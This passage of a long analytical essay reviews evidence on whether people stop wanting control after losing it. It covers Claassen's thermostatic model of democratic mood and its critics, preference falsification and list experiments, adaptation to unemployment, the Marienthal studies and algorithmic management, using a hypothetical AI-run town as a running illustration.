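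The surveys also measure approval of a political system, which is different from desire for control. Joan could rate democracy highly and still not want a vote on planning, while Victor could want a say in what happens on his street but rate democracy poorly because the old council was corrupt. Some people living under autocracies may also hide their real views from surveys (preference falsification), and support for democracy can rise when a country has just lost some of it (a thermostatic response).

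People who sincerely approve of a regime may still not act to defend it. Frederiksen's *When democratic experience distorts democracy*, a study of 43 countries, reports that citizens of young democracies punish governments that violate democratic principles, while citizens of old democracies don't. If this finding holds up, long experience of democracy may make people less likely to defend it even as they approve of it more, perhaps because they can't imagine losing it.

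Acemoglu and colleagues find some evidence that, in countries with a long history of democracy, a bad year for the economy was less likely to lead to a coup where support for democracy was higher. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because most of the surveys took place after the events they were meant to explain. They found no such benefit in countries with little history of democracy. Public support may therefore help people keep a democracy, but these results give no reason to think it would help the town's residents get their council back.

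## Whether losing democracy makes people want it back

Even if years under democracy raise support for it only slightly, people might react more strongly to losing it. According to the thermostatic hypothesis, support for democracy rises when a country becomes less democratic and falls when it becomes more so. This resembles reactance, but it describes public opinion across a whole country. The hypothesis comes from research on government policy, which found that people tend to want less public spending after the government raises it and more after the government cuts it, much as a thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets cold.

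If the hypothesis is right, the town's residents should have wanted their council more right after they lost it. They have now been without one for thirty years, so we also need to know how long the reaction lasts.

### A country's mood

The political scientist Christopher Claassen published the main test in 2020, covering 135 countries for up to 30 years. No survey had asked the same question everywhere every year, so he combined answers to 52 questions from nearly 1,400 national surveys. Some questions were about whether democracy suited the respondent's country, and others were about army rule or a strong leader. He used a statistical model to estimate each country's "democratic mood" in each year, treating the answers as imperfect measures of that single quantity.

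In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Does the Public Respond to Threats to Democracy?* (2022), Claassen cites Croatia and Venezuela as examples. Croatia was fairly authoritarian in the 1990s under Franjo Tudjman, and support for democracy was almost as high as in Scandinavia. After Tudjman died in 1999, the country became a full democracy, and by the mid-2000s support had fallen to about the world average. In Venezuela, support was average when voters elected Hugo Chávez in 1998. Ten years later, after he had dismantled much of the country's democracy, it was among the highest in the world.

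Some other countries don't fit this pattern. In Ukraine, for example, support for democracy rose after the country's experiments with it. The evidence from Venezuela is also less clear than it looks, since some of Chávez's supporters may have praised democracy in surveys because they thought he was giving it to them.

### One year and thirty years

To separate people's reaction to a change from the effect of living with its result, Claassen used an error-correction model. Leaving out economic growth and other controls, it is:

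Δmₜ = α + φ₁mₜ₋₁ + φ₂mₜ₋₂ + β₁Δdₜ + β₂dₜ₋₁ + error

Here m is mood and d is the level of democracy, both measured in standard deviations, and Δ means the change since the year before. β₁ is the immediate reaction to a change in democracy. β₂ is the yearly effect of the level a country already has. The two φ terms carry earlier moods forward, and α is a constant.

Claassen (2023), in *In the Mood for Democracy?*, gives corrected estimates of −0.061 for β₁, 0.007 for β₂, 0.464 for φ₁ and −0.479 for φ₂. Suppose a country loses one standard deviation of democracy and never gets it back:

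1. In the first year, mood rises by 0.061, because −0.061 × −1 = 0.061.
2. In the second year, democracy is no longer changing, so β₁ adds nothing. The first year's rise carries over in part (0.464 × 0.061 = 0.028), and the lower level of democracy subtracts 0.007. Mood rises by another 0.021, to 0.082.
3. In the third year, the earlier moods add 0.038 and subtract 0.029, and the lower level subtracts another 0.007. Mood rises by only 0.002, and after that it falls.

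| Years since the loss | Mood compared with before |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.06 |
| 3 | +0.08 |
| 10 | −0.01 |
| 20 | −0.12 |
| 30 | −0.21 |

So the short-run and long-run effects point in opposite directions. The reaction to the loss happens once, while the effect of having less democracy recurs every year. If nothing else changed, mood would eventually settle about 0.47 below where it started (0.007 divided by 0.015, where 0.015 is the difference between the sizes of the two φ terms). This figure is very imprecise because a small error in either φ would change it a lot.

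The long-run decline is also less certain than the first-year rise. When Claassen takes corruption into account, β₂ shrinks to 0.001 and is no longer statistically significant, while β₁ is −0.070. On those estimates, mood after thirty years is roughly where it began. Either way, his figures give no reason to expect the town's residents to want democracy more now than they did at the start, though they might have protested in the first few years.

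### Courts more than elections

Claassen then split democracy into two parts. The first covers free and fair elections and the freedoms of speech and association they depend on. The second, which he calls minoritarian, covers equality before the law, individual rights, and the power of courts and legislatures to check the government.

Only the second part showed a thermostatic effect. Its coefficient was −0.054, while the coefficient for elections was 0.011 and not statistically significant. Claassen argues that nearly everyone likes majority rule, but many people dislike it when a judge overrules a popular president or defends the rights of a group they hate. This explains why support for democracy might fall when courts get stronger, but it explains less well why support would rise when courts get weaker, unless people then see politicians breaking rules that everyone else has to follow.

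Taken literally, the result means residents would react more to losing their right to take the administration to court than to losing council elections. But the estimate for elections is imprecise. Its 95% range runs from about −0.05 to 0.07, so the effect could be nearly as large as the one for courts and rights.

### The dispute over the data

The political scientists Yue Hu, Yuehong Cassandra Tai and Frederick Solt have challenged Claassen's result in several ways. In *On Data 'Janitor Work' in Political Science* (2022), they reported that he had made errors in entering the survey data, and that his models no longer supported the thermostatic hypothesis once they corrected these. Claassen acknowledged two errors, one in a Canadian survey and one in an Asian one, but when he corrected them and reran his analysis, he got almost the same result, with β₁ moving from −0.058 to −0.061.

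Another objection is that Claassen analysed his estimates of a country's mood as if they were exact, although mood can't be observed directly and each year's estimate had a margin of error. Tai, Hu and Solt (2022), in *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*, kept his equations but took those margins into account. The thermostatic effect was no longer statistically significant, even when they increased the number of national surveys from 1,376 to 1,889. In 2024 Tai and colleagues corrected mistakes of their own, including the use of 19 surveys that had sampled too many city dwellers, but their conclusions stayed the same.

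Also in 2024, the three researchers examined how Claassen had turned survey answers into a yes or no. Suppose 100 people are asked how important honest elections are, and 40 answer "very," 35 "somewhat," 15 "not too" and 10 "not at all." Support for democracy is 40% if only the top answer counts, 75% if the top two do, and 90% if all but the bottom answer do. If a crackdown then moves ten people from "somewhat" to "very," support rises by ten points under the strictest rule and doesn't change under the other two. Claassen had used a mixture of the three rules, so the researchers tried each rule on its own as well as his mixture.

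They combined these with four ways of treating people who refused to answer or said they didn't know:

- count them as not supporting democracy, as Claassen did;
- count them as supporting it;
- assume that they are hiding an unwelcome view, which would be opposition to democracy in a democracy and support for it in an autocracy;
- leave them out.

In 11 of the 16 versions of the analysis, an increase in democracy led to a statistically significant rise in support for democracy within thirty years. The researchers judged that none showed a statistically significant fall that would be evidence for the thermostatic hypothesis.

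This makes the thermostatic effect look fragile, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero. The evidence for the opposite view is also weaker than 11 out of 16 suggests. The 16 versions share most of their data, so they are far from independent. One of them reproduced Claassen's published result exactly, so the researchers apparently treated the mood estimates as exact, as he had. If so, their own objection about margins of error applies to the 11 rises too.

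In July 2026, Claassen's publication list on the University of Glasgow's *School of Social & Political Sciences* page included no reply to these criticisms, but it included a 2025 article on a new way to measure support for democracy. He had already called the existing survey questions "pretty crude" in the interview.

It is still unclear whether a country's support for democracy reacts to recent changes. The surveys of people with different amounts of experience of democracy don't settle this, because they compare people within the same country and year. If a coup made everyone in a country keener on democracy at once, the comparison would miss it. A slow effect of experience and a quick reaction to change could both be real.

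### Losing it is not gaining it in reverse

Claassen's model has only one coefficient for changes in democracy, so the estimated effect of a loss is always the opposite of the effect of an equal gain. That estimate could be badly wrong. Suppose support falls by 0.10 after a country gains democracy and doesn't change after a country loses the same amount. With equal numbers of gains and losses, the coefficient would be −0.05. A reader would conclude that losing democracy raises support by 0.05, when it actually has no effect. Estimating separate coefficients for gains and losses would avoid the problem. The 16 versions have the same limitation, because support could rise after a gain without falling after a loss.

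People probably respond differently to losing democracy than to gaining it. Those who gain it may be disappointed by the politicians they get, while those who lose it may not notice, especially if an elected government removes it piece by piece. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the public in such countries splits over whether the leader is threatening democracy or deepening it, and that this uncertainty can discourage people from voting. People who think the leader is deepening democracy don't believe they have lost it, so they have no reason to want it back.

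In a Niskanen Center interview, the political scientist Sara Wallace Goodman says that people in the United States, Britain and Germany share many ideas about what good citizens do, but respond to threats to democracy along party lines. Those who want to do more usually support parties out of power. A country's average level of concern could therefore stay the same while half the public grows more alarmed and the other half less.

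*Democracy I Like*, an experiment with imaginary governments in Germany and Poland, suggests who might resist. Polish democracy was weakening at the time, and Poles who were dissatisfied with how it worked were more likely to punish a government for undemocratic acts. People in both countries defended whatever they personally considered important to democracy, whether or not political theorists would agree. If the town's residents had thought of democracy mainly as fair treatment and punctual services, they might not have seen the end of the council as a loss of democracy.

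People can also want democracy back and not get it. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, elected governments have eroded democracy in 25 countries since 1990, and only four of those countries have recovered its original quality. Three of those recoveries are too recent to call lasting. People in the other 21 countries may still have cared about democracy, since a leader who controls the courts and the media can survive a lot of opposition. According to *The Way Back After Backsliding* (2026), researchers have studied the public's role in the decline of democracy far more than its role in restoring it.

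### Ten people who keep quiet

Surveys become less reliable when a country loses democracy, because people who want it back may not dare to say so (preference falsification). The bias can go either way. Many dictatorships call themselves democracies, so it may be safe to tell a stranger that democracy is good but much riskier to say that the army shouldn't rule.

The economist Timur Kuran argued in 1991 that the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone because of preference falsification, in which people's public opinion of the regime can differ from their private one. In his account, people compare the discomfort of pretending with the danger of speaking out. The danger shrinks as more people protest, so each person has a threshold for how much opposition they need to see before they join in.

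Suppose ten residents of the AI-run town are deciding whether to protest. Nine of them would each join once a certain number of people were already protesting: 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The tenth would never join. The first resident protests alone, and the second joins her. The other seven who might join need to see at least three protesters, so no one else does. An official sees two protesters and assumes that the other eight residents are satisfied, although seven of them would join a large enough protest.

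Then the system refuses to renew the licence of a café owner, one of the two residents with a threshold of 3. This angers her enough to lower her threshold to 2, so she joins the two people already protesting. That makes three protesters, which is enough for the other resident with a threshold of 3 to join. The fourth protester brings in the fifth, and so on. The protest grows from two people to nine because one person's threshold fell by one.

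A regime can therefore look accepted until days before it falls. People can't easily see the fall coming because they don't know one another's thresholds for joining a protest, and they may not know how many of their neighbours are only pretending to accept the regime. In the town, this ignorance could last a long time because residents send their complaints to the system, not to each other, and so see no protesters.

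The last few people may have joined because they didn't want to be the only ones still defending the system, so we can't conclude that all nine had always wanted a council. Once a regime has fallen, having liked it becomes risky, and people have a reason to exaggerate how much they hated it. A high threshold also doesn't have to come from fear, since Victor might see no point in protesting until enough people have joined to give them a chance of winning.

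### Counting without confessing

Researchers can look for hidden opinions with a list experiment, which lets people express a risky view without admitting to it individually. They randomly assign people to see either a few harmless statements or the same statements plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, not which ones.

In the town, the harmless statements might be "I like gardening," "I own a bicycle" and "I watch football," and the sensitive one might be "I would rather have an elected council run planning." If the first group agrees with 1.40 statements on average and the second with 1.75, the difference suggests that 35% of residents want a council. If only 15% say so when asked directly, about 20% of residents seem to be hiding that preference.

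This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 500 people in each group and answers that typically vary by 0.8 statements, the 35% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of about 2 points, but it might measure only what people are willing to say.

Political scientists have run list experiments in Russia and China, usually to check whether people support their leaders as much as they claim. Measured support has tended to be lower in these experiments than in answers to direct questions, though hidden dissent may not explain the whole gap.

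People may skim or lose count when a list is longer, which lowers the estimate for the statement researchers added. If that statement is "I support the president," careless counting makes him look less popular, and researchers may wrongly conclude that people overstate their support out of fear when asked directly. In the town, where the added statement is about wanting a council, careless counting would make that desire look weaker. Researchers can check for this problem by adding a harmless statement instead. If 60% of people say they drink coffee but the list method gives 52%, something other than fear caused the 8-point gap.

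The list also fails to hide people's answers when they agree with all of the statements or none. A resident who gardens, cycles, watches football and wants a council would have to answer "four," which reveals that she wants a council. She might say "three" to be safe, which would make the estimate too low. Researchers reduce this problem by choosing harmless statements that few people would all agree with. They can do less about people who don't believe the survey is anonymous. If Nadia thinks the licensing system can read her answers, she may leave the council out of her count.

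### Faded or unspoken

A single list experiment can show that a desire is hidden, but not that it has faded. If it showed that 35% of residents wanted a council after thirty years, we wouldn't know whether the figure was once 80% or had always been 35%. We would need to ask the same residents both directly and with a list, soon after the council closed and again years later. If the direct figure fell while the list figure stayed the same, people still wanted a council but had become less willing to say so. If both fell by similar amounts, people had probably stopped wanting a council, unless they had also stopped trusting the list.

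This would separate Nadia from Joan fairly well. Victor isn't afraid to say what he wants, so either method would count him as wanting a council. The survey would need another question to find out whether he thought he could ever get one. None of this would measure how much anyone wanted a council. Tai and colleagues point out that the usual questions don't ask people to weigh democracy against other things they value, such as a policy they like or their own party winning. Joan might agree that a council would be nice but be unwilling to give up an evening for it.

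People who hide their views are harder to distinguish from people who have rationalized the regime. Both praise it while it looks permanent, and both may turn against it when it starts to fall, so a sudden revolution is consistent with either explanation. Before the regime starts to fall, though, only those who have rationalized it should praise it even when they are sure nobody can identify them.

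A hidden desire can also fade later. Nadia praises the system in front of her daughter because a child might repeat what she hears. The daughter grows up without hearing anyone argue for a council, so when she is old enough to answer a survey, she may sincerely say that she sees no reason to want one.

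## Whether people get used to unemployment and the loss of daily agency

The surveys about democracy sample different people each time, but some unemployment surveys follow the same people from before they lose their jobs until years afterward. Unemployment also affects daily life more than the loss of a council does. People without work have less say over how they earn a living and what they can afford, and the benefits office may decide which jobs they have to accept. They also lose income, status, colleagues and a sense of purpose, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from losing control.

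### Following the same people

Hedonic adaptation is the return of reported well-being towards its earlier level after a good or bad change. Some psychologists used to think it happened after almost everything. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* describes a strong version of this view, in which each person has a happiness "set point" that depends mostly on genes and personality, and returns to it quickly, completely and inevitably. If that were true, people who lost their jobs would be about as happy as before within a few years.

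Much of the early evidence compared different people at a single point in time. Several studies found that people with paralysed legs were not much less happy than others. But Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) point out in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* that the injured people may have been unusually happy beforehand, because extraverts tend to be happier and to do more things that risk spinal injury. A panel survey avoids this problem by interviewing the same people every year.

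Clark and colleagues used the first twenty years of a West German panel, from 1984 to 2003, in which people rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Leaving out controls such as health and income, their model is:

satisfaction = a + θ₀U₀ + θ₁U₁ + θ₂U₂ + θ₃U₃ + θ₄U₄ + θ₅U₅ + error

Here a is a separate constant for each person, which accounts for some people being more cheerful than others. U₀ is 1 for someone in their first year of unemployment and 0 for everyone else. U₁ does the same for the second year, and so on up to U₅, which covers five years or more. The six θ terms should be about equally negative if people never adapt, and the later ones should be close to zero if people adapt completely.

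During the survey, 1,087 men and 1,019 women became unemployed. The table shows how much lower their satisfaction was than when they were outside the labour force (retired or studying, for example), with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors.

| Time unemployed | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | −0.76 (±0.09) | −0.53 (±0.09) |
| 1–2 years | −0.78 (±0.16) | −0.34 (±0.16) |
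| 2–3 years | −0.59 (±0.22) | −0.34 (±0.25) |
| 3–4 years | −0.67 (±0.31) | −0.49 (±0.34) |
| 4–5 years | −0.85 (±0.44) | −0.34 (±0.55) |
| 5 years or more | −0.52 (±0.38) | −0.15 (±0.54) |

Men show little sign of adapting in the first five years. After that, their loss is about a third smaller than in the first year, but the estimate is very imprecise, and they may have recovered most of the loss or none of it. The figures for women after four years come from too few people to support a firm conclusion.

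The later figures also depend on who stays unemployed, since people leave the group when they find work or retire. The constants account for differences in how cheerful people generally are, but not for differences in how fast they adapt. If people who get used to unemployment search less and so stay unemployed longer, the last row will make adaptation look more common than it is.

Men's satisfaction started to fall years before they lost their jobs. It was 0.15 points lower three to four years before the loss and 0.27 points lower in the final year. They may have seen the loss coming, or problems at work may have made them unhappy and later led to their losing their jobs. Either way, a study that compared unemployed men only with themselves a year earlier would underestimate how far their satisfaction had fallen.

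### Unemployment and widowhood

Clark and colleagues applied the same method to other events. Widowhood caused the largest immediate drop in satisfaction, but most of the drop had disappeared after two years. People who had divorced at least five years earlier were, if anything, more satisfied. The sample included only 123 widowers and 377 widows, so the size of the recovery from widowhood is uncertain, though its direction is fairly clear.

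Hedonic adaptation concerns how people feel about their lives, so it can't show whether they still want what they lost. A widow whose satisfaction has recovered may still wish her husband were alive. Joan's contentment is therefore weak evidence that she has stopped wanting a say, and an unemployed man's unhappiness is weak evidence that he still wants a job.

*Back to baseline in Britain* (Clark and Georgellis, 2013) found much the same pattern in eighteen years of British data. People adapted quickly and completely to widowhood and divorce, but not to unemployment. The results were similar for life satisfaction and for a twelve-item scale of psychological functioning.

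In an earlier study, *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 people in Germany over 15 years. Life satisfaction fell when people lost their jobs and then moved back towards its earlier level, but on average it didn't fully recover, even after they found work. This study and the one by Clark and colleagues used the same German panel, so they don't independently confirm each other.

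People vary a lot around these averages. A draft of the study by Clark, Georgellis and colleagues (2002) reported considerable differences in how people reacted and adapted. *Predicting wellbeing over one year using sociodemographic factors, personality, health behaviours, cognition* cites a meta-analysis that found unemployment could have lasting effects, but that some people adapted to events that others did not. So some unemployed people may be as content as Joan even though the average unemployed person isn't.

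In 2001, Clark, Georgellis and Sanfey reported that losing a job reduced satisfaction less among people who had been unemployed more in the past. This could mean that people get used to repeated unemployment, but it could also mean that they never fully recovered from earlier job losses. Suppose a man rates his life at 7 while employed, 6 while unemployed and 6.5 after he finds work again. If he then loses that job and falls back to 6, the second drop is half the size of the first, but he is no happier than he was during his first spell of unemployment.

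### Satisfaction and daily feelings

People can be dissatisfied with their lives without feeling bad most of the time. Andreas Knabe and colleagues (2010) asked employed and unemployed people in Germany to describe how they had felt during each episode of the previous day. The unemployed were less satisfied with life, but their days felt no worse overall. They felt worse than employed people while doing similar things, but not working left them more time for things they enjoyed, which made up the difference.

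A hedonist, who counts only feelings, would conclude that unemployment had done these people little harm, while someone who trusts people's judgments of their own lives would conclude that it had done a lot. The residents of the AI-run town might also have pleasant days and still think their lives were going worse than they should.

In the British results, psychological functioning didn't recover either, which makes it less likely that unemployment affects only how people judge their lives. Asking about a single day may also miss worries that come and go, such as whether savings will last.

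### Income, status or control

Lost income doesn't explain the German results. Clark and colleagues compared people with similar household incomes and found the same pattern when they left income and health out of the model.

Lacking a job doesn't explain most of the drop in satisfaction either. Men were about a point less satisfied in their first year of unemployment than when they were employed, but only 0.23 points less when they were outside the labour force. Women were almost equally satisfied in employment and outside the labour force. However, many people outside the labour force chose to be there, to study or raise children, so the comparison partly reflects choice.

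Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found that unemployed people became more satisfied with life when they retired, although they still had no job. Retirement made little difference to people who had been working. The researchers attributed this to identity, because unemployed people fail to meet the social norm that working-age people should work, and that norm no longer applies to them once they retire.

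Control could explain some of this too. Retired people no longer have to look for work or satisfy a benefits office, so they can decide how to spend their days. Retirement gives them a more respectable status and more control at the same time, so the study can't fully separate their effects.

People who are laid off, whether through dismissal or a plant closure, suddenly lose control over something important. Yet Clark and colleagues found that, after accounting for whether people were currently working, layoffs reduced satisfaction only in the year they happened and the year before. Most of the lasting harm therefore seems to come from the situation people live in afterward, not from having someone else make the decision. The town's residents are also in a lasting situation, since they continue to live without a council.

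But the town's residents don't face the same shame as unemployed people. Clark reported in 2003 that unemployment hurt British men less when more of the people around them were also unemployed. Everyone in the town has lost the council, so nobody looks like a failure for lacking a vote. The panel studies probably exaggerate how unhappy the residents would be if most of the harm of unemployment comes from lost status, but they are a better guide if most of it comes from lost control. None of them measured how much control people had or wanted, so we can't tell from them which is right.

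### Marienthal without work

The best-known study of what unemployed people want took place in Marienthal, a small industrial town near Vienna whose textile factory had closed. According to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*, researchers under the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld worked there from November 1931 to May 1932, when about half of the workers were unemployed and unemployment affected three quarters of families. The team collected records on 478 families, life histories from 62 people, time sheets from 80 people and meal records from 40 families, according to the history site Migrant Knowledge (2020). Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel published the results as a book in 1933.

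People had far more free time than before, but they read less. Between 1929 and 1931, loans from the workers' library fell by 49%, even though the library had stopped charging for them and had recently acquired another library's books. The average number of books per reader fell from 3.23 to 1.60. If both figures cover the same readers and periods, about as many people used the library as before but each borrowed half as much, so they hadn't stopped wanting to read altogether.

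The children of Marienthal seemed to want less too. In a 1932 report, Lazarsfeld compared their wish lists with those of children elsewhere. The things they asked for were worth 1.50 schillings on average, compared with 4 schillings for the other children. The Marienthal children also used far more subjunctives. A child might write, for example, that she would like a doll if it were possible. This suggests that some still wanted more than they asked for. A child who knows her father has no job may ask for a pencil because that's all she expects to get, or because she doesn't want to upset him.

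People's withdrawal from politics is the change closest to a loss of desire for control. Lazarsfeld wrote that politics had once been at the centre of the town's intellectual life. Adults had since stopped reading the newspaper even when they got it free, and had resigned from political organizations even when membership cost nothing, so lack of money alone doesn't explain their withdrawal.

They may have run out of hope instead. If people thought no party could reopen the factory, they had little reason to attend meetings, however much they wanted a say. The introduction to an English edition of the book, *Marienthal* (2017), describes a vicious cycle in which people with fewer opportunities aspire to less and then stop using the opportunities they still have. This cycle could produce someone like Victor as easily as someone like Joan. The researchers couldn't use newspapers and membership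 lists to tell the two apart.

Other studies from the Great Depression found similar resignation. In 1938, Lazarsfeld and Philip Eisenberg reviewed more than 100 of them. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, summarize the general conclusion that unemployed people lost purpose, confidence and time structure, which led to apathy rather than political radicalization. This is evidence against the idea that people generally demand more control after losing it, at least when the loss lasts for months or years and they see no way to reverse it.

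Kasy and Lehner also point out that the original study had no comparison group of people who had kept their jobs. Austrian politics was in crisis in the early 1930s, so people may also have been leaving political organizations in towns that still had factories.

### Marienthal with guaranteed work

Ninety years later, the Austrian employment service offered jobs to the long-term unemployed in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that now includes Marienthal. From October 2020 to March 2024, every resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months could join the programme. The economist Maximilian Kasy and the social policy researcher Lukas Lehner helped to design it as an experiment.

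The researchers sorted the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people and randomly chose one person from each pair to start four months before the other. Participants got about eight weeks of training, then a subsidized job with an ordinary employer or a job in a new social enterprise. The enterprise did carpentry, gardening and renovation, and participants could propose projects, such as a workshop for restoring furniture.

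Kasy and Lehner surveyed both groups in February 2021, two months after the early group was due to start work and just as the late group was starting its training. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The first row combines the next five with a measure of social contact. The p-values are one-sided.

| | Early group | Late group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of work, combined | 0.68 | 0.57 | .001 |
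| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | .003 |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | .029 |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | .057 |
| Collective purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | .157 |
| Time structure | 0.72 | 0.67 | .173 |
| Well-being over the past two weeks | 0.73 | 0.58 | .033 |
| Social status | 0.59 | 0.60 | .614 |

The survey covered only about 20 people in each group, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. On an average day since the programme began, about 53% of the early group had a job, compared with 6% of the late group. If all the benefits came through employment, the effect of having a job would be roughly twice as large as the differences in the table.

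The well-being questions asked how people had recently felt, for example whether they had been in a good mood or woken up rested. The improvement is some evidence that unemployment affects feelings, contrary to what Knabe and colleagues found, but the evidence is weak because the estimate is imprecise and symptoms of anxiety and depression showed no clear change.

Status may seem unaffected in the table only because it had risen in the late group before anyone in it started work. Compared with unemployed people in similar towns, the late group already placed themselves higher in society (by 0.115, standard error 0.051) and were more likely to say that their lives had recently improved, though their incomes were almost the same. Expecting a job or starting the training may have been enough to make them feel better about their place in society. This comparison with other towns is less reliable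 than the randomized one because only about a third of the people there answered the survey.

In a second survey a year later, participants still reported more of the benefits of work than people in the other towns did (0.65 against 0.52), so the early gains were not just due to the excitement of a new job.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from money. The early group's average income was €1,280 a month, compared with €888 for the late group. Kasy and Lehner think this gap is unlikely to explain the large effects. They cite an American study that found no evidence that cash payments improved people's psychological well-being, though a review of research in poorer countries found a small benefit. The effect of control is even harder to isolate, because none of the survey's measures of work covered how much say people had in it. Its questions about "preferences" covered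 things such as risk, patience and trust, but not the desire for control.

### Taking the job

The programme resembles a test of whether people still want something after a long time without it. Participants had been unemployed for an average of about four and a half of the previous ten years. Unemployed people in Austria usually have to accept suitable jobs or risk losing their benefits, but participants could refuse without penalty. None of those offered a job after the training refused it.

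Some of them had seemed to give up. In a separate study that Kasy and Lehner summarize, interviewers found that a group of participants with health problems or broken work histories had stopped hoping for a stable job elsewhere and were grateful for this one. One participant, a 60-year-old with several degrees, had sent more than 600 applications in three years and come to think his wish for a job was hopeless. He took a job archiving the history of Marienthal. Like Victor, he seems to have still wanted a job after losing confidence that he could get one.

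Acceptance might still overstate how many people wanted to work. The jobs paid more than benefits did, so someone who wanted only the money would also have accepted. Of the 112 people who were eligible during the programme, 80 had found a job, and the other 32 may include some who no longer wanted one. A person can also want a job without wanting control, and be glad to have someone else make all the decisions.

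Participants also worked somewhat more outside the programme. Over three and a half years, they averaged 198 days in unsubsidised jobs, compared with 169 for similar people in the other towns. Coaching may explain this, or success in one job may have made another seem worth applying for.

### Disability and prison

Disability can also reduce people's control over their daily lives, if they need help to dress or can't get into a building. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* quotes a review by Diener and colleagues, which concluded that people did not fully adapt to unemployment or severe disability even after many years. Lucas found in 2007 that people in German and British panels became less satisfied with life after becoming disabled and recovered little. But Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee found in 2008 that disabled people in Britain regained a good part of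 their lost well-being, though less after severe disabilities.

These studies are hard to interpret as evidence about control because disability can also bring pain and extra costs. A person's health may also keep getting worse, so someone who adapts to using a stick but then needs a wheelchair may report the same low satisfaction each year despite getting used to each change.

Long-term prisoners lose far more control than either group. Susie Hulley, Ben Crewe and Serena Wright (2016) surveyed prisoners in England and Wales who had received long life sentences when they were young. Prisoners further into their sentences generally described their problems as less severe than those who had recently started did. The survey compared different prisoners, so it can't show how much any of them changed, but it suggests that people can learn to live with very little control.

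If people become less distressed after losing control, that doesn't suggest they have stopped wanting it. Few prisoners would turn down release, even if they had stopped being angry about their sentence years ago.

### Wanting less without feeling better

The people of Marienthal seemed to want less, giving up books and politics, but they did not become content. If people lowered their aspirations to protect themselves from disappointment, as the sour-grapes view predicts, it doesn't seem to have worked very well. Unemployed men in Germany were still much less satisfied after four years.

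Large panels in two countries show that unemployment keeps satisfaction low for years, at least on average and especially for German men. The evidence that people also come to want less is much weaker. It comes mainly from one town during a depression, and most of it concerns what people did or asked for rather than what they wanted. None of these studies measured both wants and well-being in the same people over time, so the people who stopped wanting things may not have been the ones who stayed unhappy.

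The evidence is weaker still for the desire for control. Interest in politics was the only want that seemed to shrink in Marienthal that was about having a say, and despair could explain its decline as well as indifference could. A panel survey could test this directly by asking people every year how much say they want at work and in government and how satisfied they are. If people wanted less say during unemployment while their satisfaction stayed low, it would be much harder to argue that people who stop asking for control have accepted losing it.

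## How workers respond over years to algorithmic management

People can also lose control at work while keeping their jobs. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or discipline workers. A delivery app might offer a courier an order, set her fee, time her journey, collect the customer's rating, and close her account if her ratings fall too far. Like the residents of the AI-run town, she is subject to a system that keeps making decisions about her under rules she can't change. But she can quit, so a workforce may seem content only because the workers who most disliked losing control have left.

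### What the software decides

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The survey covered 15 ways of using software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. Instructing includes allocating shifts, tasks or clients. Monitoring includes tracking workers' speed, location, fatigue or tone on calls. Evaluating means setting targets, rewarding or penalizing performance, or ranking workers on a leaderboard.

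In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm used at least one of these tools, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. Firms in Europe and Japan were less likely to use software to evaluate workers. About 35% of the European firms did so, and across all six countries only 14% of firms used a tool to penalize poor performance.

Workers report much less algorithmic management than managers do. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* reports that researchers for the European Commission surveyed 70,316 people across the EU in 2024 and 2025. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), software automatically set the schedules of 24% of workers and assigned tasks to 21%. Only 2% faced strong forms of both digital monitoring and algorithmic management.

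Both surveys could be right. The OECD asked managers whether their firm had a tool, not how many people it affected, and its definition includes software that only collects data about workers. If every firm in a country used scheduling software for a quarter of its staff, all managers would say yes but only a quarter of workers would.

Neither figure shows whether a person can overrule the software. *Algorithmic Management* describes three levels that Wood distinguished in 2021. At the "conditional" level, managers step in when the system prompts them. At the "high" level, the system runs without needing them. At the "full" level, the only one much like the town, they can't intervene.

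The same tool can also give one person more control and another less. Of the managers in the OECD survey who used these tools, 60% thought their decisions had improved, partly because they had more autonomy. But 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they couldn't follow the software's logic.

### A hundred small choices

Lindsey Cameron, a management professor at the Wharton School, studied ride-hail work for seven years, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Micro-Choices and Games Motivate Gig Workers*. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling*, an interview about her 2024 study, she explains why drivers go along with an app that manages them. A driver may complete only a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. Cameron thinks these interactions produce consent, by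 which she means enthusiastic compliance, because each one gives the driver a small but real choice.

Some drivers follow all the app's suggestions, hoping to earn more. Others try to manipulate it by switching it off and on, moving to a busier area, or declining several rides in a row to push up prices. Cameron argues that both groups feel they have a choice, and that this feeling keeps them online, which is one of the company's main aims.

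Sociologists studied consent at work long before apps existed. *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026) describes Burawoy's account of how employers combine consent with coercion. Early factories relied on strict discipline and the constant threat of unemployment, but after the Second World War coercion became less visible and employers found subtler ways to get people to work.

If Cameron is right, small choices could make people more willing to accept a lack of control over larger matters. But drivers may still want control. A driver who declines four rides to raise the price of the fifth is trying hard to control what she earns. She may be directing her desire for control at the choices the app offers, or she may not care who writes the rules. These small choices may also be enough to meet her psychological need to act willingly.

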